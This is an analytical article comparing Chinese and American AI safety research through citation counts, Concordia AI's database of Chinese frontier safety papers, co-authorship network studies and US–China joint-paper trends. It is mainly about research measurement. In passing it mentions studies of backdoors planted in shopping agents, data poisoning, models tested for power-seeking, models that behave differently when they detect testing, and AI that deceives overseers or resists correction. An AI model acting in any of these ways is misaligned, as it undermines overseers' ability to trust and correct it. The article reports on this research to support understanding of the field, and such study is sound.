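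Carnegie Mellon's articles average 90.3 citations each and Tsinghua's average 56.5. A few highly cited papers can raise an average, so it helps to look separately at the top-cited articles, for which ETO also gives counts and averages. The last two columns below are calculated from ETO's figures.

| | Articles | Citations per article | Top-cited articles | Part of its articles that are top-cited | Citations per article, excluding top-cited |
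|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 48.1 | 1,643 | 13.9% | 17.9 |
| China | 6,772 | 35.5 | 916 | 13.5% | 14.2 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 646 | 90.3 | 126 | 19.5% | 23.6 |
| Tsinghua | 588 | 56.5 | 145 | 24.7% | 21.7 |

Chinese safety articles are almost as likely as American ones to be among the most cited tenth of their year, and Tsinghua has more of these top-cited articles than any other organisation. American articles average more citations largely because of the most highly cited ones. Carnegie Mellon's 126 top-cited articles average 366 citations, while Tsinghua's 145 average 163. The two universities' other articles have nearly the same average.

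Article age explains some of the remaining gap between the countries. Chinese output grew late in the period, so a typical Chinese article has had less time to collect citations. The top-cited measure is fairer to China than the plain average because it compares each article only with others from the same year.

Companies account for a smaller share of the articles. Tencent (162 articles) and Alibaba (125) both published more safety articles than Meta (124), and both average slightly more citations per article.

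### Why citations received don't show who gave them

Multiplying each country's articles by its average citations per article gives about 569,000 citations to American safety articles and 240,000 to Chinese ones. These totals combine citations from all countries, and ETO doesn't break them down by the citing author's country. They therefore don't show whether Chinese researchers rely more on American safety research than on their own, or how much Americans use Chinese research. If 150,000 of the citations to Chinese articles came from Chinese authors and 20,000 from Americans, Chinese safety research would have a large domestic readership and little American use. If 60,000 came from Chinese authors and 80,000 from Americans, American researchers would be citing it heavily. Both cases give the same average of 35.5 citations per article.

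Home bias makes the first case quite possible. It could also inflate the American total, because American authors have written more safety articles and so have more chances to cite one another. Citations to a joint paper count toward both countries' totals, and the citing papers may not be about safety.

The downloadable *Country AI Activity Metrics* dataset from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) lists the total citations to the articles each country published in a given year, but not where those citations come from. ETO's cross-border dataset doesn't show this either, because it covers only joint papers.

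A researcher could build the missing table from public data. CSET has released its AI safety labels for English-language papers published after 2009 in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research that also records authors' institutions and each paper's references. ETO made the labels with the same classifier it uses for its own corpus. The researcher could count how many references in safety papers with Chinese authors are to papers with American authors, then do the same in the other direction. The counts would be affected by the classifier's errors and by missing affiliations, but they would show how often each country's safety papers cite the other country's research, which ETO's current figures can't show.

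### What a broad definition can hide

ETO deliberately defined AI safety broadly, and it warns that readers who care mainly about longer-term risks may have a different body of research in mind. The notable clusters of safety research it selected for its 2024 post covered data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of inputs unlike the training data. Most of these concern faults in ordinary deployed systems. The count also includes work on AI that deceives its overseers or resists correction, but that work is only a small part of the total.

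Another count gives some sense of how much the definition of AI safety affects the results. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to 2026, based on titles and abstracts. The model labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety papers, and the share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. ETO's estimate for all AI research between 2017 and 2022 was about 2%, several times the conference share in 2019. The comparison is loose because the two pools of papers differ, but work on fairness, explainability and robustness was already common by 2019, and much of it probably fell outside the narrower conference count.

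China could have either a strong or a very weak presence in research on advanced AI and still account for about 12% of safety articles. If a twentieth of ETO's 56,000 articles dealt with advanced AI, there would be 2,800 of them. Whether Chinese authors wrote none of these or a fifth of them would make a difference of 560 articles, or one percentage point in China's share of all safety research.

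## Concordia AI's database of Chinese frontier safety papers

ETO's definition is too broad to show how much Chinese research deals with advanced AI. Concordia AI counts that research directly. According to The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Concordia AI calls itself the only social enterprise in China focused on AI safety and governance, and has bases in Beijing and Singapore. Brian Tse founded and runs it. The organisation advises on Chinese AI policy, helps build up technical safety research in China and promotes cooperation with other countries.

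Since October 2023, Concordia AI has published a series of reports titled *The State of AI Safety in China*. The Spring 2024 edition mostly covers laws, diplomacy, company practices and expert opinion, but one chapter counts Chinese papers on frontier AI safety. Concordia AI has also published the list of papers it counted.

Concordia AI has a stake in the field it measures. It organised China's first AI safety and alignment fellowship, and it published a framework for managing frontier AI risks with Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory whose papers it also counts, as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports. In the 2024 edition, it disclosed that it had taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and said that none of that work was connected with the report. Its interest in the field's growth gives it some reason to be generous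 about which papers it includes, but its selection rules are strict and readers can check the list paper by paper.

### Which papers qualify

For the Spring 2024 edition, Concordia AI collected papers and preprints released between April 2023 and May 2024. To be included, a paper had to study frontier AI and have a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors".

Concordia AI took its idea of frontier AI from the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, and sorted AI systems by how general they are and how much harm they could do:

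| | Less potential for harm | More potential for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems | Excluded, e.g. AlphaGo, AlphaFold | Included, e.g. models for bioengineering |
| General-purpose models | Excluded, e.g. GPT-3 | Included, e.g. GPT-3.5, Llama 2 |

In practice, nearly all the papers concern large language models or AI for scientific research. Concordia AI acknowledges that the rule excludes many safety papers on smaller models, but it prefers a list it can be confident about.

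The test excludes a large share of Chinese safety research. Most of the Chinese robustness research that Toner and Acharya found in CSET's map was about adversarial examples, often for image classifiers, and such papers would fail the test regardless of quality. Concordia AI's list was growing by nearly 15 papers a month in early 2024, or about 180 a year, while ETO's figures imply roughly 2,100 Chinese safety articles in 2024. Concordia AI was therefore counting roughly a twelfth as many papers as ETO.

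Concordia AI's list also differs from ETO's in requiring a substantial Chinese contribution. If a Stanford team wrote a paper with one co-author in Nanjing who helped with a single experiment, ETO's whole counting would credit the paper to China in full, whereas Concordia AI would presumably leave it out. Its list should therefore lean towards research led by Chinese teams, which makes it a better starting point for studying what those teams build on. It is less suitable for measuring how common joint papers are, because the requirement excludes some of them.

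### What the 2024 edition found

Concordia AI counted an average of 6 papers a month over the first seven months and nearly 15 a month over the next six, or about 130 papers in total.

Part of the rise probably came from researchers moving to new models. A team that attacked small text classifiers in 2022 and large language models in 2024 would enter the count in 2024, even though its subject hadn't changed. The period began a few months after ChatGPT's release, when few research groups anywhere had published on models of that kind. Concordia AI's figures can't distinguish this shift from new interest in safety.

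Concordia AI sorted the papers by topic, using categories adapted from those of Dan Hendrycks, an American researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety.

| Direction | What it covers | An example from the 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Controlling what AI systems are inclined to do, and making their actions beneficial | Tianjin University researchers tested whether developers can control a model's values across languages |
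| Robustness | Withstanding outside disturbance, including attacks | Peking University and WeChat AI planted backdoors in web-shopping agents |
| Systemic safety | Wider risks such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes | Fudan University researchers worked on watermarks for model-written text |
| Monitoring: evaluations | Detecting dangerous capabilities as they emerge | Tianjin University tested models for power-seeking and self-awareness |
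| Monitoring: interpretability | Explaining what happens inside a model | Peking University researchers decoded beliefs from a model's internal activations |

A further monitoring category took in the remainder, such as work on calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right).

Alignment was the most common research direction. Concordia AI judged that the research had become more relevant to severe risks. Alignment papers had moved beyond refining reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, to subjects such as getting several AI agents to follow social norms. Evaluation papers had begun to test for chemical and biological misuse as well as toxic or biased text.

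The database contains few interpretability papers. This is partly because, as Concordia AI notes, much interpretability work uses small models, which are easier to analyze, and the frontier rule excludes such work. But Toner and Acharya had no such rule, and they also found China far behind the United States in interpretability in the years up to 2020. China was therefore probably still weak in interpretability in 2024, though less so than the database suggests.

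An American researcher's classification scheme will put Chinese papers under American headings whether or not the people who wrote them thought of their work in those terms. Shared headings are therefore weak evidence that Chinese researchers took their agenda from the West.

### How a group becomes "key"

The first author of a machine-learning paper is usually the person who did most of the work, often a student, and the last is usually the senior researcher who supervised it. Concordia AI used this convention to identify key research groups. It calls each paper's last two or three authors "anchor authors" and treated a group as key if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author on three or more papers in the list.

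Eleven groups met the criteria for inclusion, down from 13 in the October 2023 edition. Concordia AI dropped five for publishing too little, merged two Tsinghua University groups led by the same professor, Huang Minlie, and added four. It attributed the fall to stricter criteria and said that the number of Chinese groups interested in safety was rising. Most of the eleven were in universities, mainly in Beijing and Shanghai.

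The method is good at finding prolific professors but less good at measuring institutions. A laboratory with one professor who supervised three papers counts as a key group, while a laboratory that published ten papers, each with different senior researchers in the final author positions, does not. The rule also works poorly on short author lists, because the last three authors of a three-author paper include the student listed first.

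Papers with foreign supervisors raise a harder problem. If a Shanghai student writes most of a paper during a year at Berkeley, the last-listed authors may all be American professors. The paper could then count towards China's monthly total without helping any Chinese group to qualify. A researcher could use the anchor authors' affiliations to find out how often someone abroad was guiding work that the list treats as Chinese, which can't be learned from the totals.

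Concordia AI tried to gauge the groups' quality by their anchor authors' honours. In eight of the eleven groups, at least one anchor author had received a best-paper award or nomination at a leading machine-learning conference, or appeared on a Stanford list of the most cited 2% of scientists in each field. Six groups met the first criterion and seven the second, so five met both.

The 2024 analysis used citation data only here, and the data had little to do with safety. The Stanford list ran only to the end of 2022, before the period that the papers cover. It also ranks people on everything they have published, so a professor could earn a place with a decade of work on machine translation. Concordia AI calls both honours incomplete and lagging measures. They show that established scientists had taken up safety research, but they are weak evidence of who reads the safety papers.

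### ByteDance in America and Microsoft in China

Two of the eleven groups show how much can depend on the meaning of "Chinese".

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, entered the list in 2024 through its Responsible AI team. Concordia AI left ByteDance off its map of the groups' locations, explaining in a footnote that researchers based in the United States had done the relevant safety work. It still counts ByteDance as a Chinese group, along with Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in China.

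No single test of nationality gives that result. Classifying groups by the company's home country would include ByteDance and exclude Microsoft, and classifying them by where the researchers work would do the opposite. If the other nine groups qualify whichever test is used, the totals are as follows.

| Test | ByteDance's US-based staff | Microsoft Research Asia | Key groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's home country | Chinese | American | 10 |
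| Where the researchers work | American | Chinese | 10 |
| Either is enough (matches Concordia AI's list) | Chinese | Chinese | 11 |
| Both are necessary | Not Chinese | Not Chinese | 9 |

The generous test is reasonable for a directory of groups worth knowing about, since someone organising a safety workshop in Beijing would want to invite both. It causes problems when the aim is to find out which groups depend on which others.

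The Center for AI Safety listed a ByteDance team's paper on unlearning, which means making a trained model lose unwanted knowledge or behaviour, among the best machine-learning safety papers of 2023. A study that classified papers by company nationality would count this as American recognition of Chinese research, even though the team worked in the United States. The same problem affects the team's own references. Researchers who work in the United States and talk mostly to other researchers there may cite American papers for the same reasons that their neighbours at Stanford do, but a table based on company nationality would record those citations as Chinese dependence on America.

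The Microsoft laboratory complicates the division between American and Chinese research in another way. Its researchers wrote a preprint with a Chinese institute, the International Digital Economy Academy, that tried to improve on Constitutional AI, a method from the American company Anthropic in which a model checks its answers against written principles. Researchers in China were building on an American idea, but some of them worked for an American company. The laboratory's Societal AI team also wrote a preprint with the University of Science and Technology of China on preventing the misuse of AI in chemistry. A database that assigns the laboratory to the United States would count the chemistry preprint as a joint US–China paper, even if every author worked in China.

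Cases like these could noticeably shift the results in a list of about 130 papers, where three are enough to make a group, though they might not matter in a collection of thousands. The safest course would be to calculate every figure both ways and report both results.

### From 15 papers a month to more than 50

The latest edition came out on 14 July 2026 with an interactive companion website, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. It covers July 2025 to June 2026.

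The podcast host Nathan Labenz looked through the website after a trip to China that month. In Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he put Chinese output at 50 to 60 frontier safety papers a month by mid-2026, up from "a couple" a month in 2023. His 2023 figure seems too low, at least for most of that year, since Concordia AI's average for April to October 2023 was 6 a month. Output has grown eight- to tenfold from that average and has nearly quadrupled since early 2024.

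Percentage growth has slowed. Output rose from 6 papers a month to nearly 15 in about half a year, or roughly 15% a month, and then to about 55 over more than two years, or about 5% a month. The slower rate is still around 75% a year, about twice the yearly growth rate that ETO's figures imply for Chinese safety research between 2019 and 2024. The two periods barely overlap, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that safety researchers have been moving to large models as well as growing in number.

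A higher volume of papers also makes it easier to qualify as a key group. The 2024 rule requires three papers from one senior researcher, which was hard to meet when the whole list gained about 130 papers in 13 months. It is easy to meet at 50 to 60 papers a month, so a longer list of key groups under that rule wouldn't by itself show that safety research had spread to more institutions.

Shanghai AI Lab accounts for about one in ten papers in the database, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. That is a large share for one institution, and it is more notable because Concordia AI has published a framework with the lab.

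Cognitive Revolution also describes interpretability as on the rise in China. Labenz cites two papers from March 2026. One studies the gap between a model's polite surface behaviour and its internal representations, and the other looks for the components that produce safe behaviour. The papers show that the subject is active, but not whether its share of the list has grown since 2024.

To compare China with the United States, Labenz asked AI chatbots how many safety papers appear each month in the United States or the English-speaking world. Their estimates ranged from 50 to a few hundred. He offers this as a rough guide, and it is no more than that, because nobody applied Concordia AI's rules to the American papers. At the low end, the two countries would publish about the same number of papers, and at the high end the United States would publish several times as many as China.

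### Similar papers and borrowed ideas

Labenz thinks nearly every Chinese safety paper has a close American counterpart. For instance, a Chinese study of models that behave differently when they detect they are being tested resembles work from Anthropic. Topic labels like Concordia AI's make such matches easy to find, but a resemblance alone doesn't show that the Chinese work depends on the American work.

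He gives an example from an event around the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where he saw a presentation on confining a model's hazardous abilities to particular components, called experts, which the developer could then switch off. He thought the method closely resembled one that the American firm AE Studio had developed with Anthropic. According to the show notes, the Chinese version was developed independently. That may be true, but the Chinese team might also have read the American work, or both teams might have started from the same older paper on training a model so that different kinds of knowledge end up in different places. A database that filed both papers under "alignment" would not distinguish these possibilities.

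Readers can sometimes tell them apart by the references. In September 2025, researchers at Shanghai AI Lab and elsewhere published R²AI, a paper on making AI systems resistant to known threats and resilient to new ones. Its opening paragraph, where authors usually explain what motivated them, cites *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and others. The citation is a dated link to a particular foreign work. Nobody has gathered the other links of this kind.

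The research chapter of the 2024 edition has no count of foreign co-authors or of the citations that the papers make or receive. Its descriptions do mention some foreign collaboration. For example, an "international research team" that included a Shanghai Jiao Tong University professor studied the dangers of AI agents in science. But these mentions aren't enough to calculate the percentage of papers with foreign co-authors.

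Concordia AI's work is strong evidence that Chinese researchers are writing a growing number of papers on frontier safety, and decent evidence about which subjects they prefer and which professors lead the work. Its monthly counts, research directions and key groups do not show how often Chinese papers cite American ones.

### Matching the list to reference data

A researcher could add the missing information by looking up each title in OpenAlex and counting references by country, as with CSET's labelled papers. Many papers appear as both a preprint and a conference paper, and a catalogue may list the two versions separately, so the researcher would have to merge them before counting.

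About 130 papers with 40 references each, an assumed but plausible number, would yield 5,200 references. That sounds like plenty. But references within one paper resemble one another, because the same authors chose them all, so the number of papers limits the precision more than the number of references does. Suppose the share of references that goes to American papers varies from one Chinese paper to the next with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of papers:

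15 ÷ √130 ≈ 1.3 points

For a direction with only five papers, the standard error would be 15 ÷ √5, or about 6.7 points, which is too large to say much about interpretability in 2024. At 50 to 60 papers a month, a year would add at least 600 papers, enough to compare the larger directions and to see whether the American share is changing.

Measuring American citations of Chinese papers is harder. OpenAlex also records which later papers cite a given paper, so one could count the American papers that cite those on Concordia AI's list to see whether Americans use the work at all. But calculating citation intensity also requires the total number of references in American frontier safety papers, and Concordia AI lists only Chinese papers. The researcher would have to build an American list under the same rules, perhaps by starting from CSET's labelled papers and keeping those on large models.

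A table of the newest papers would also be skewed, because they have full reference lists but hardly any citations. It would show Chinese reliance on American work but make American use of Chinese work look close to zero. Counting only the citations each paper receives in its first two years would avoid this, but papers from the first half of 2026, when Chinese output was highest, won't have two full years of citations until 2028.

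## Co-authorship networks within the AI safety field

Concordia AI's list covers Chinese papers and their senior authors, but not how often those authors write with people abroad. Other researchers have mapped co-authorship in AI safety, drawing each author, institution or country as a point and linking two points when they share a paper. Few of these maps record countries, and in those that do, China's position depends heavily on how the researchers chose the papers.

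### Safety and ethics researchers at twelve conferences

Roytburg and Miller (2026) examined a different divide in the largest map, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They asked whether people who study AI safety work with people who study AI ethics, which includes subjects such as bias, fairness and accountability.

The researchers collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conference venues: four in machine learning, five in language processing and three devoted to ethics or security. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to select the papers that were mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

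The 2025 preprint of *Mind the Gap!* selected safety papers with a keyword filter and then a language model. In a hand-labelled test, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers but also let through 41% of the papers that weren't about safety. Of the papers that passed the filter, the language model kept 98% of those from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and 35% of those from language-processing venues. If Chinese groups favour some venues over others, that difference alone could change their share of the data.

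The choice of keywords could also affect the results. The preprint lists about 80 of its 114 safety keywords, and these don't include "adversarial example" or "backdoor", though China is especially strong in research on attacks against models. Papers on such attacks can still be included through broad keywords like "testing", but probably less reliably than papers on reward hacking.

Roytburg and Miller also labeled each paper by its keywords, dividing its safety matches by all its matches. A paper with only safety words scores 1, one with only ethics words scores 0, and anything in between is "mixed". They scored authors the same way, using all their papers. To keep the author network from becoming too sparse, they dropped authors with only one paper, leaving 4,564, or 22% of the total.

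Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join two people from the same group. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure can exceed both of the others because a link between the groups counts against each group separately but only once in the total. For every link between the groups, there are 73.5 ÷ 26.5 = 2.77 links inside safety and 68.2 ÷ 31.8 = 2.14 inside ethics:

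(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83.1%

The match with the published figure suggests that every link in the calculation was safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics. But 51% of the authors in the network were mixed, so the calculation either left them out or assigned each of them to one side. If it left them out, "over 80% of collaborations" describes only authors who worked on only one side, and the divide is weaker than it sounds.

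Some of Roytburg and Miller's other results are weaker than they first appear. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration has little to do with the divide. Within five steps through the network, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels. However, the figure for pairs of ethics researchers was even lower, at 15.0%.

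Roytburg and Miller don't break their results down by country or institution. Chinese authors are almost certainly in the data, since Chinese groups publish a lot at these conferences, but the results don't show whether they are in the middle of the network or at its edge. The filtered papers are public, so someone could match the authors to their institutions and calculate homophily by country. They would first need to reconsider the rule that excludes authors with only one paper, because it removes more authors from a country whose output has grown recently, where more of them are newcomers.

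Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because working together is direct evidence of engagement. They regard citations as noisy and see their one-way direction as a further difficulty. That is reasonable when studying whether two communities are separate, but a study of which country depends on the other needs to know who cites whom.

### Two hundred hand-picked papers and an assortativity of 0.087

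Two doctoral students in the social sciences mapped a smaller network in 2026, using 200 safety papers published between 2015 and 2025. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and more than 95% of the institutions were connected in a single network. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities were more central. Researchers with more than one affiliation, many of whom had moved between universities and companies in mid-career, connected much of the network.

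The students report an assortativity of 0.087 for the institutional network. Assortativity measures whether points link to others of their own kind more than chance would produce. Here the kind seems to be the type of institution, such as a university, a company or a nonprofit. In its standard form:

r = (s − c) ÷ (1 − c)

Here s is the share of links that join two institutions of the same type, and c is the share expected by chance, calculated by squaring each type's share of all link ends and adding the squares. (The numerator, s − c, is the modularity from CSET's map, with types in place of clusters.) A value of 1 means that institutions link only to their own type, 0 means that they do so as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means that they do so less often than that.

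If universities have 60% of the link ends, and companies and nonprofits have 20% each, chance alone would make 44% of links join institutions of the same type (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04). With an assortativity of 0.087, about 49% would do so, which is close to free mixing. The same formula gives a much higher assortativity, about 0.66, for the homophily figures in *Mind the Gap!*. Safety authors have about 55% of the link ends there and ethics authors 45%, so chance alone would make about 51% of links join authors from the same group.

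Neither number measures collaboration between countries. If every link in a network joined a university to a company in the same country, its assortativity by type would be −1, the most mixed possible, but its assortativity by country would be +1. A field could therefore look open by the first measure even if its American and Chinese researchers never wrote a paper together.

The students could calculate the country version, but their corpus is poorly suited to it. They started from landmark papers and added others by following social media, online forums and Google Scholar searches for prominent researchers. They then checked the corpus against four reading lists: a forum's selection of its best posts on AI safety, the recommended materials of a research centre at Berkeley, a Harvard syllabus by Boaz Barak, and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks. Their stated aim was to capture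 what practitioners regard as the canon. The lists are by and for people who read English-language safety writing, so a Chinese paper is included only if those people have noticed it.

Readers objected that 200 papers was too few. One suggested adding the output of fellowship programmes that train safety researchers, which might bring the total to 400 or 500. But the programmes this reader named are mostly American and British, so the larger corpus would probably be just as Western.

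Another reader proposed a citation network, which the students had considered and decided against. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, and the students saw no convincing way to correct for this in a field that moves quickly through posts and preprints. They also thought citations were more ambiguous than publicly acknowledged co-authorship, and they were studying collaboration rather than influence.

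### How hand-picking can distort both size and closeness

Selection bias is hard to avoid in studies of AI safety research because the field has so few venues of its own. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) had this problem when comparing safety papers with ethics papers. The ethics sample was the complete proceedings of two conferences, 1,775 papers. The safety sample, 1,780 papers, extended an earlier collection with work from 35 prominent labs and individual researchers identified in previous surveys of the field. Unlike the ethics sample, it therefore depended on judgments about who was prominent. One of the surveys was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which was written entirely by researchers at American institutions.

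Curators who mostly read American work will tend to miss Chinese papers, especially those without an American co-author. A corpus they build by hand can therefore make China's share of AI safety research look smaller, and its ties to American partners stronger, than they are. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of 1,000 Chinese safety papers have an American co-author, and that the curators find 20% of these joint papers and 4% of the rest. Their corpus would hold 20 joint papers and 36 others, so about 36% of its Chinese papers would be joint, compared with 10% of all Chinese safety papers.

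### Country rankings from a phrase search

*AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) seems to be the first quantitative survey of the field to select papers by searching a database for fixed phrases. With this method, researchers choose the phrases but not the individual papers. Juric and colleagues wrote 13 searches for subjects such as adversarial robustness, fairness and value alignment, and adjusted them until about 90% of a sample of results was relevant. Covering 1985 to 2019, they found a significant increase in research from 2015, with interpretability contributing the most growth. They didn't look at countries or co-authors.

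In *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) searched titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI" and analysed 608 documents from 1995 to June 2025. They used the same phrases as just one of the 13 earlier searches.

| Country | Documents | Share of 608 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 227 | 37.3% |
| United Kingdom | 115 | 18.9% |
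| Germany | 55 | 9.0% |
| China | 49 | 8.1% |
| Australia | 30 | 4.9% |

Hong Kong has a separate entry with 11. Peking University, with 7 documents, is the only mainland Chinese institution among the 20 most productive.

Azmi and colleagues' search found 4.6 US documents for every Chinese one, while ETO's much broader classifier gives a ratio of 1.7. The search phrases are the most likely reason for most of the difference, because a Chinese team that writes about jailbreaks or backdoors may never use the words "AI safety". The search also covered only what Scopus indexes. Concordia AI found about 130 Chinese papers on frontier safety from a 13-month period, well over twice as many as Azmi and colleagues found on all of AI safety from 30 years.

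The phrases also favour people who have long used them. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who writes about the risks of superintelligence, is an author of 25 of the 608 documents, half as many as all of China. Louisville ties with Oxford as the most productive institution. The phrases also picked up a review of battery management for aircraft, which is among the 20 most cited documents.

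Azmi and colleagues mapped co-authorship among countries with at least three papers, using fractional counting so that papers with many partners wouldn't dominate. They describe strong clusters around the United States, Britain, Germany and China, with smaller ones around India, Brazil, Italy and South Korea, and Europe acting as a bridge. But their abstract names only the United States, Britain and Germany as having the strongest links. They give no figures for pairs of countries, so China's prominence on the map may reflect its number of papers more than its partnerships. The article is also careless in places (it gives two different citation totals), so small differences between its figures don't deserve much weight.

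### Central, peripheral or absent

In studies of related subjects, China's prominence varies widely with what is counted. *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall* (2024) maps papers on language models in general, not just those on safety. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua are major hubs, and Peking University is among the institutions with the shortest average distance to all the others in the network. By contrast, *SafetyPrompts* (2024) reviews 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models and finds that 16 of the 20 most prolific organisations are American. Tsinghua, with four datasets, is the only one from mainland China.

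| Corpus | How papers got in | China's place |
|---|---|---|
| Language models in general | No safety filter | Central |
| ETO | Classifier with a broad definition of safety | Second, 12% of articles |
| Azmi and colleagues | Two English phrases | Fourth, 8% of documents |
| SafetyPrompts | Open safety datasets | One organisation in the top 20 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, keywords, language model | Not reported |
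| The 200-paper map | Western reading lists and forums | Not reported |

China's apparent share of research also varies by topic within a single study. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, analysed 692 papers on bias in AI, which belong on the ethics side of Roytburg and Miller's divide. Chinese authors contributed 19.1% of the work on bias in language models but only 1.5% of the work on general fairness. A study limited to one of these topics would have shown China as either a major contributor or a nearly absent one.

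Shrestha and colleagues also count the joint papers for each pair of countries, which the safety maps do not. Americans wrote 29 papers with British co-authors, 17 with Canadians, 14 with Germans and 13 with Chinese. China and Germany each had 60 papers in the corpus, so about 22% of Chinese papers and 23% of German papers had American co-authors. For Britain, with 79 papers, the share was 37%. On this evidence, Chinese bias researchers work with Americans about as often as German ones do, though the one-paper difference between China and Germany is not meaningful. The US–China total for the whole decade is also below the 25 joint papers that ETO requires for a single year.

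## Papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers

Thirteen joint papers on AI bias in a decade are too few to show a trend. In AI as a whole, American and Chinese researchers write several thousand papers together each year, which is enough to look for one. Whether collaboration appears to have grown or shrunk depends on whose count one uses and whether one measures the number of joint papers or their share.

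### A decline that disappeared

The 2022 edition of the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counted 9,660 joint US–China papers in 2021, five times as many as in 2010 (Stanford HAI, *China and the United States*, 2022). American and British researchers, the next most productive pair, wrote 3,560. But the number of US–China papers had fallen slightly since peaking in 2019. Raymond Perrault, who co-chaired the Index's steering committee, said it was unclear whether the data were lagging, the dip was temporary, or something more fundamental had changed.

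The data on joint papers were probably lagging. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, report that, according to the 2023 edition, joint papers grew by 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the smallest yearly rise since 2010. If so, the number didn't fall in any of those years. The 2023 edition also put growth since 2010 at about fourfold instead of fivefold.

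Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory tracks AI research, patents and investment in a dashboard called the Country Activity Tracker. The observatory found that joint US–China AI papers rose by about 3% from 2020 to 2021. In a Japanese government count of all fields, US–China papers fell by 5% over the same period.

In early 2025, The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* reported from ETO's data that researchers in the two countries had written more than 46,000 AI papers together over the previous decade. The AI Index's figures suggest a higher total. They show about 1,900 joint papers in 2010 and 9,660 in 2021. If the number grew at a steady rate between those years, there were about 55,000 joint papers from 2012 to 2021, and a decade ending later should contain more. The two sources probably define an AI paper differently, so combining early years from one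 with later years from the other would produce a meaningless trend.

### Number and share

The number of joint papers can rise while their share of each country's research falls. By ETO's count, Chinese AI research output grew by 119% between 2019 and 2024, and American output by roughly a third. Had the number of joint papers stayed the same, their share of Chinese output would have dropped by more than half and their share of American output by about a quarter. The measured decline in collaboration would therefore depend on which country's output was used as the denominator.

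Joint papers grew by only 3% in 2021, while ETO describes AI research as a whole as booming, so the joint share of all AI papers very likely fell.

Joint papers make up a fairly small share of each country's AI research. If all 46,000 had appeared between 2019 and 2024, they would make up about 10% of the Chinese AI articles that ETO counts for those years and 18% of the American ones. Many are older, so the true shares are probably lower. Min and colleagues put joint papers at less than 12% of China's AI papers, and papers with no foreign co-author at more than 70%. They conclude that China's growth came mainly from its own efforts.

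Li and colleagues studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences and found that the US–China pair accounted for about 12.4% of all international collaboration in 2020–2024, more than any other pair. This percentage leaves out domestic papers. It would stay the same if researchers everywhere halved their foreign collaboration, so it can't show whether the two countries are withdrawing from international work in general.

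In machine learning the figure was only about 8%, and the share of author pairs from any two different countries had dropped to about 5%. Li and colleagues blame deteriorating US–China relations. However, they also found that the share of machine-learning papers with company co-authors fell sharply, to 11.4%, and worse relations with China wouldn't obviously stop American professors from writing with American companies such as Google. Li and colleagues suggest separate reasons for that fall, such as companies building their own research teams. A simpler possible explanation is that the database lacks affiliations for many recent machine-learning papers, which would lower both figures. Even so, joint papers may be uncommon in the field. WIRED found 141 among 5,290 papers at the NeurIPS conference.

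### Four phases and a split since 2022

The longest view comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), writing in the journal *Science and Public Policy*. They analysed 1.4 million publications in Web of Science from 2000 to 2025 and divided the history of international AI collaboration into four phases:

- From 2000 to 2009, Western countries led a network with a single centre.
- From 2010 to 2016, China rose and the network gained a second centre.
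- From 2017 to 2021, collaboration peaked even as political relations worsened.
- Since 2022, the network has been going through what they call "strategic bifurcation", a split into two parts.

The main finding about the network is that China and the United States are central to it in different ways. China publishes the most papers, but the United States retains more structural influence. Network researchers measure this kind of influence, called centrality, in several ways. Degree counts a country's partners, strength counts the papers it wrote with them, and betweenness counts how often it lies on the shortest path between two other countries.

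Suppose that China and the United States write papers together in a network with 40 other countries. The United States also writes with all 40, China writes with ten of them, and the 40 never write with one another. If the United States stopped collaborating, 30 countries would lose their only link to the network, whereas none would if China stopped. The United States would have the higher betweenness even if China published twice as many papers.

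In the conference papers that Li and colleagues studied, the United States accounted for 34.6% of international collaboration in 2020–2024 and China for 29.8%. Min and colleagues describe American collaboration as more diverse than Chinese collaboration.

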